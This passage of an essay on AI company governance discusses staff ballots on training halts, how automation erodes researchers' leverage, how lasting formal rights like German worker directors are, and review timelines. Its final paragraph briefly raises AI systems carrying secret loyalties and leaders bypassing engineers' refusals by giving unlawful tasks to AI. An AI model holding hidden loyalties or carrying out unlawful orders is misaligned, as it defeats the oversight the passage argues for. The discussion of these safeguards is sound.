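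Suppose the board has halted training and 90 per cent of staff want it to resume. They could use the same ballot, disclose the same information and give their reasons to the same reviewer, but the halt would stay in force throughout. If the reviewer thought the board had misread a test, he could say so publicly, and the board would have to answer in writing within 14 days. Neither he nor the staff could restart training. A mistaken halt might therefore last a long time, so the rules could also require the board to publish fresh reasons every 60 days.

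No procedure could prevent staff who lost from threatening to resign together, but the directors would be better placed to resist. If 90 per cent of the staff had signed a public letter but only 55 per cent had opposed the halt in a secret ballot, the directors would know that many signatories might not leave. At OpenAI in 2023, such a procedure would have let staff make the directors explain Altman's dismissal, but not reinstate him.

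### Whether the leverage will last

Executives have little reason to accept such limits unless someone presses them to, and staff may lose the power to press them as AI takes over their work. Stix and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that AI researchers are these companies' scarcest and most valuable workers, which gives the companies a strong incentive to automate their work. By then, Google was already using AI to write more than a quarter of its new code.

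In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within six months and might write essentially all of it within a year (quoted in Stix et al.). AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, though writing code is only one part of research.

Some people conclude that staff must turn their leverage into formal rights soon or lose it. This is probably correct for most employees, because a threat by 700 people to leave is much weaker if the company can manage with only 100 of them.

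The researchers who remain after AI takes over most of the work might have more leverage than before, though. Suppose a company needs 1,000 equally productive researchers, and AI then takes over 90 per cent of their work, leaving 100. The departure of 20 researchers would have reduced the company's research by 2 per cent before the change, but would reduce it by 20 per cent afterwards.

But the other 900 researchers in the example would be looking for work, and some of them could replace the 20 who left. The remaining experts would gain lasting leverage only if they knew things others could not learn quickly, and they would lose even that leverage once AI could do the rest of their work.

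That would make formal limits more important, because twenty researchers can make demands in private and are likely to be rich and close to the company's leaders. A procedure with written reasons and an outside reviewer would restrain them and protect their colleagues.

Formal rights can outlast the bargaining power that won them, depending on where they are written down. Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons lasted less than seven years because executives could delete it. A German law, by contrast, still required companies incorporated before August 1994 to keep their worker directors two decades later. Jäger and colleagues explain that these companies cannot avoid the requirement by reincorporating, and that the Federal Constitutional Court upheld it in 2014 after shareholders challenged it. But the same law took the right away from workers at new companies, so even a right in legislation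 lasts only as long as legislators support it.

Germany's rules on worker directors would also work poorly for an automated company because they depend on the number of employees. An AI company that shrank from 4,000 people to 400 could lose its worker directors just as its models became most powerful. A law for AI companies could instead base the right to worker directors on how capable a company's models are or how much computing power it uses.

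A right to stop work also loses its value if development moves too fast for anyone to check. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to review it, along with a rule about which checks must finish before the next step. Without such a rule, a tester might discover a serious fault in one model only after the company had used that model to train the next.

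The right to refuse is the most vulnerable to automation, because a leader who can give an unlawful task to an AI system does not need to ask an engineer. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse and have their systems audited for secret loyalties. Companies would also have to train their models to refuse any order an engineer may refuse, and keep requiring several people to approve any change to that training.
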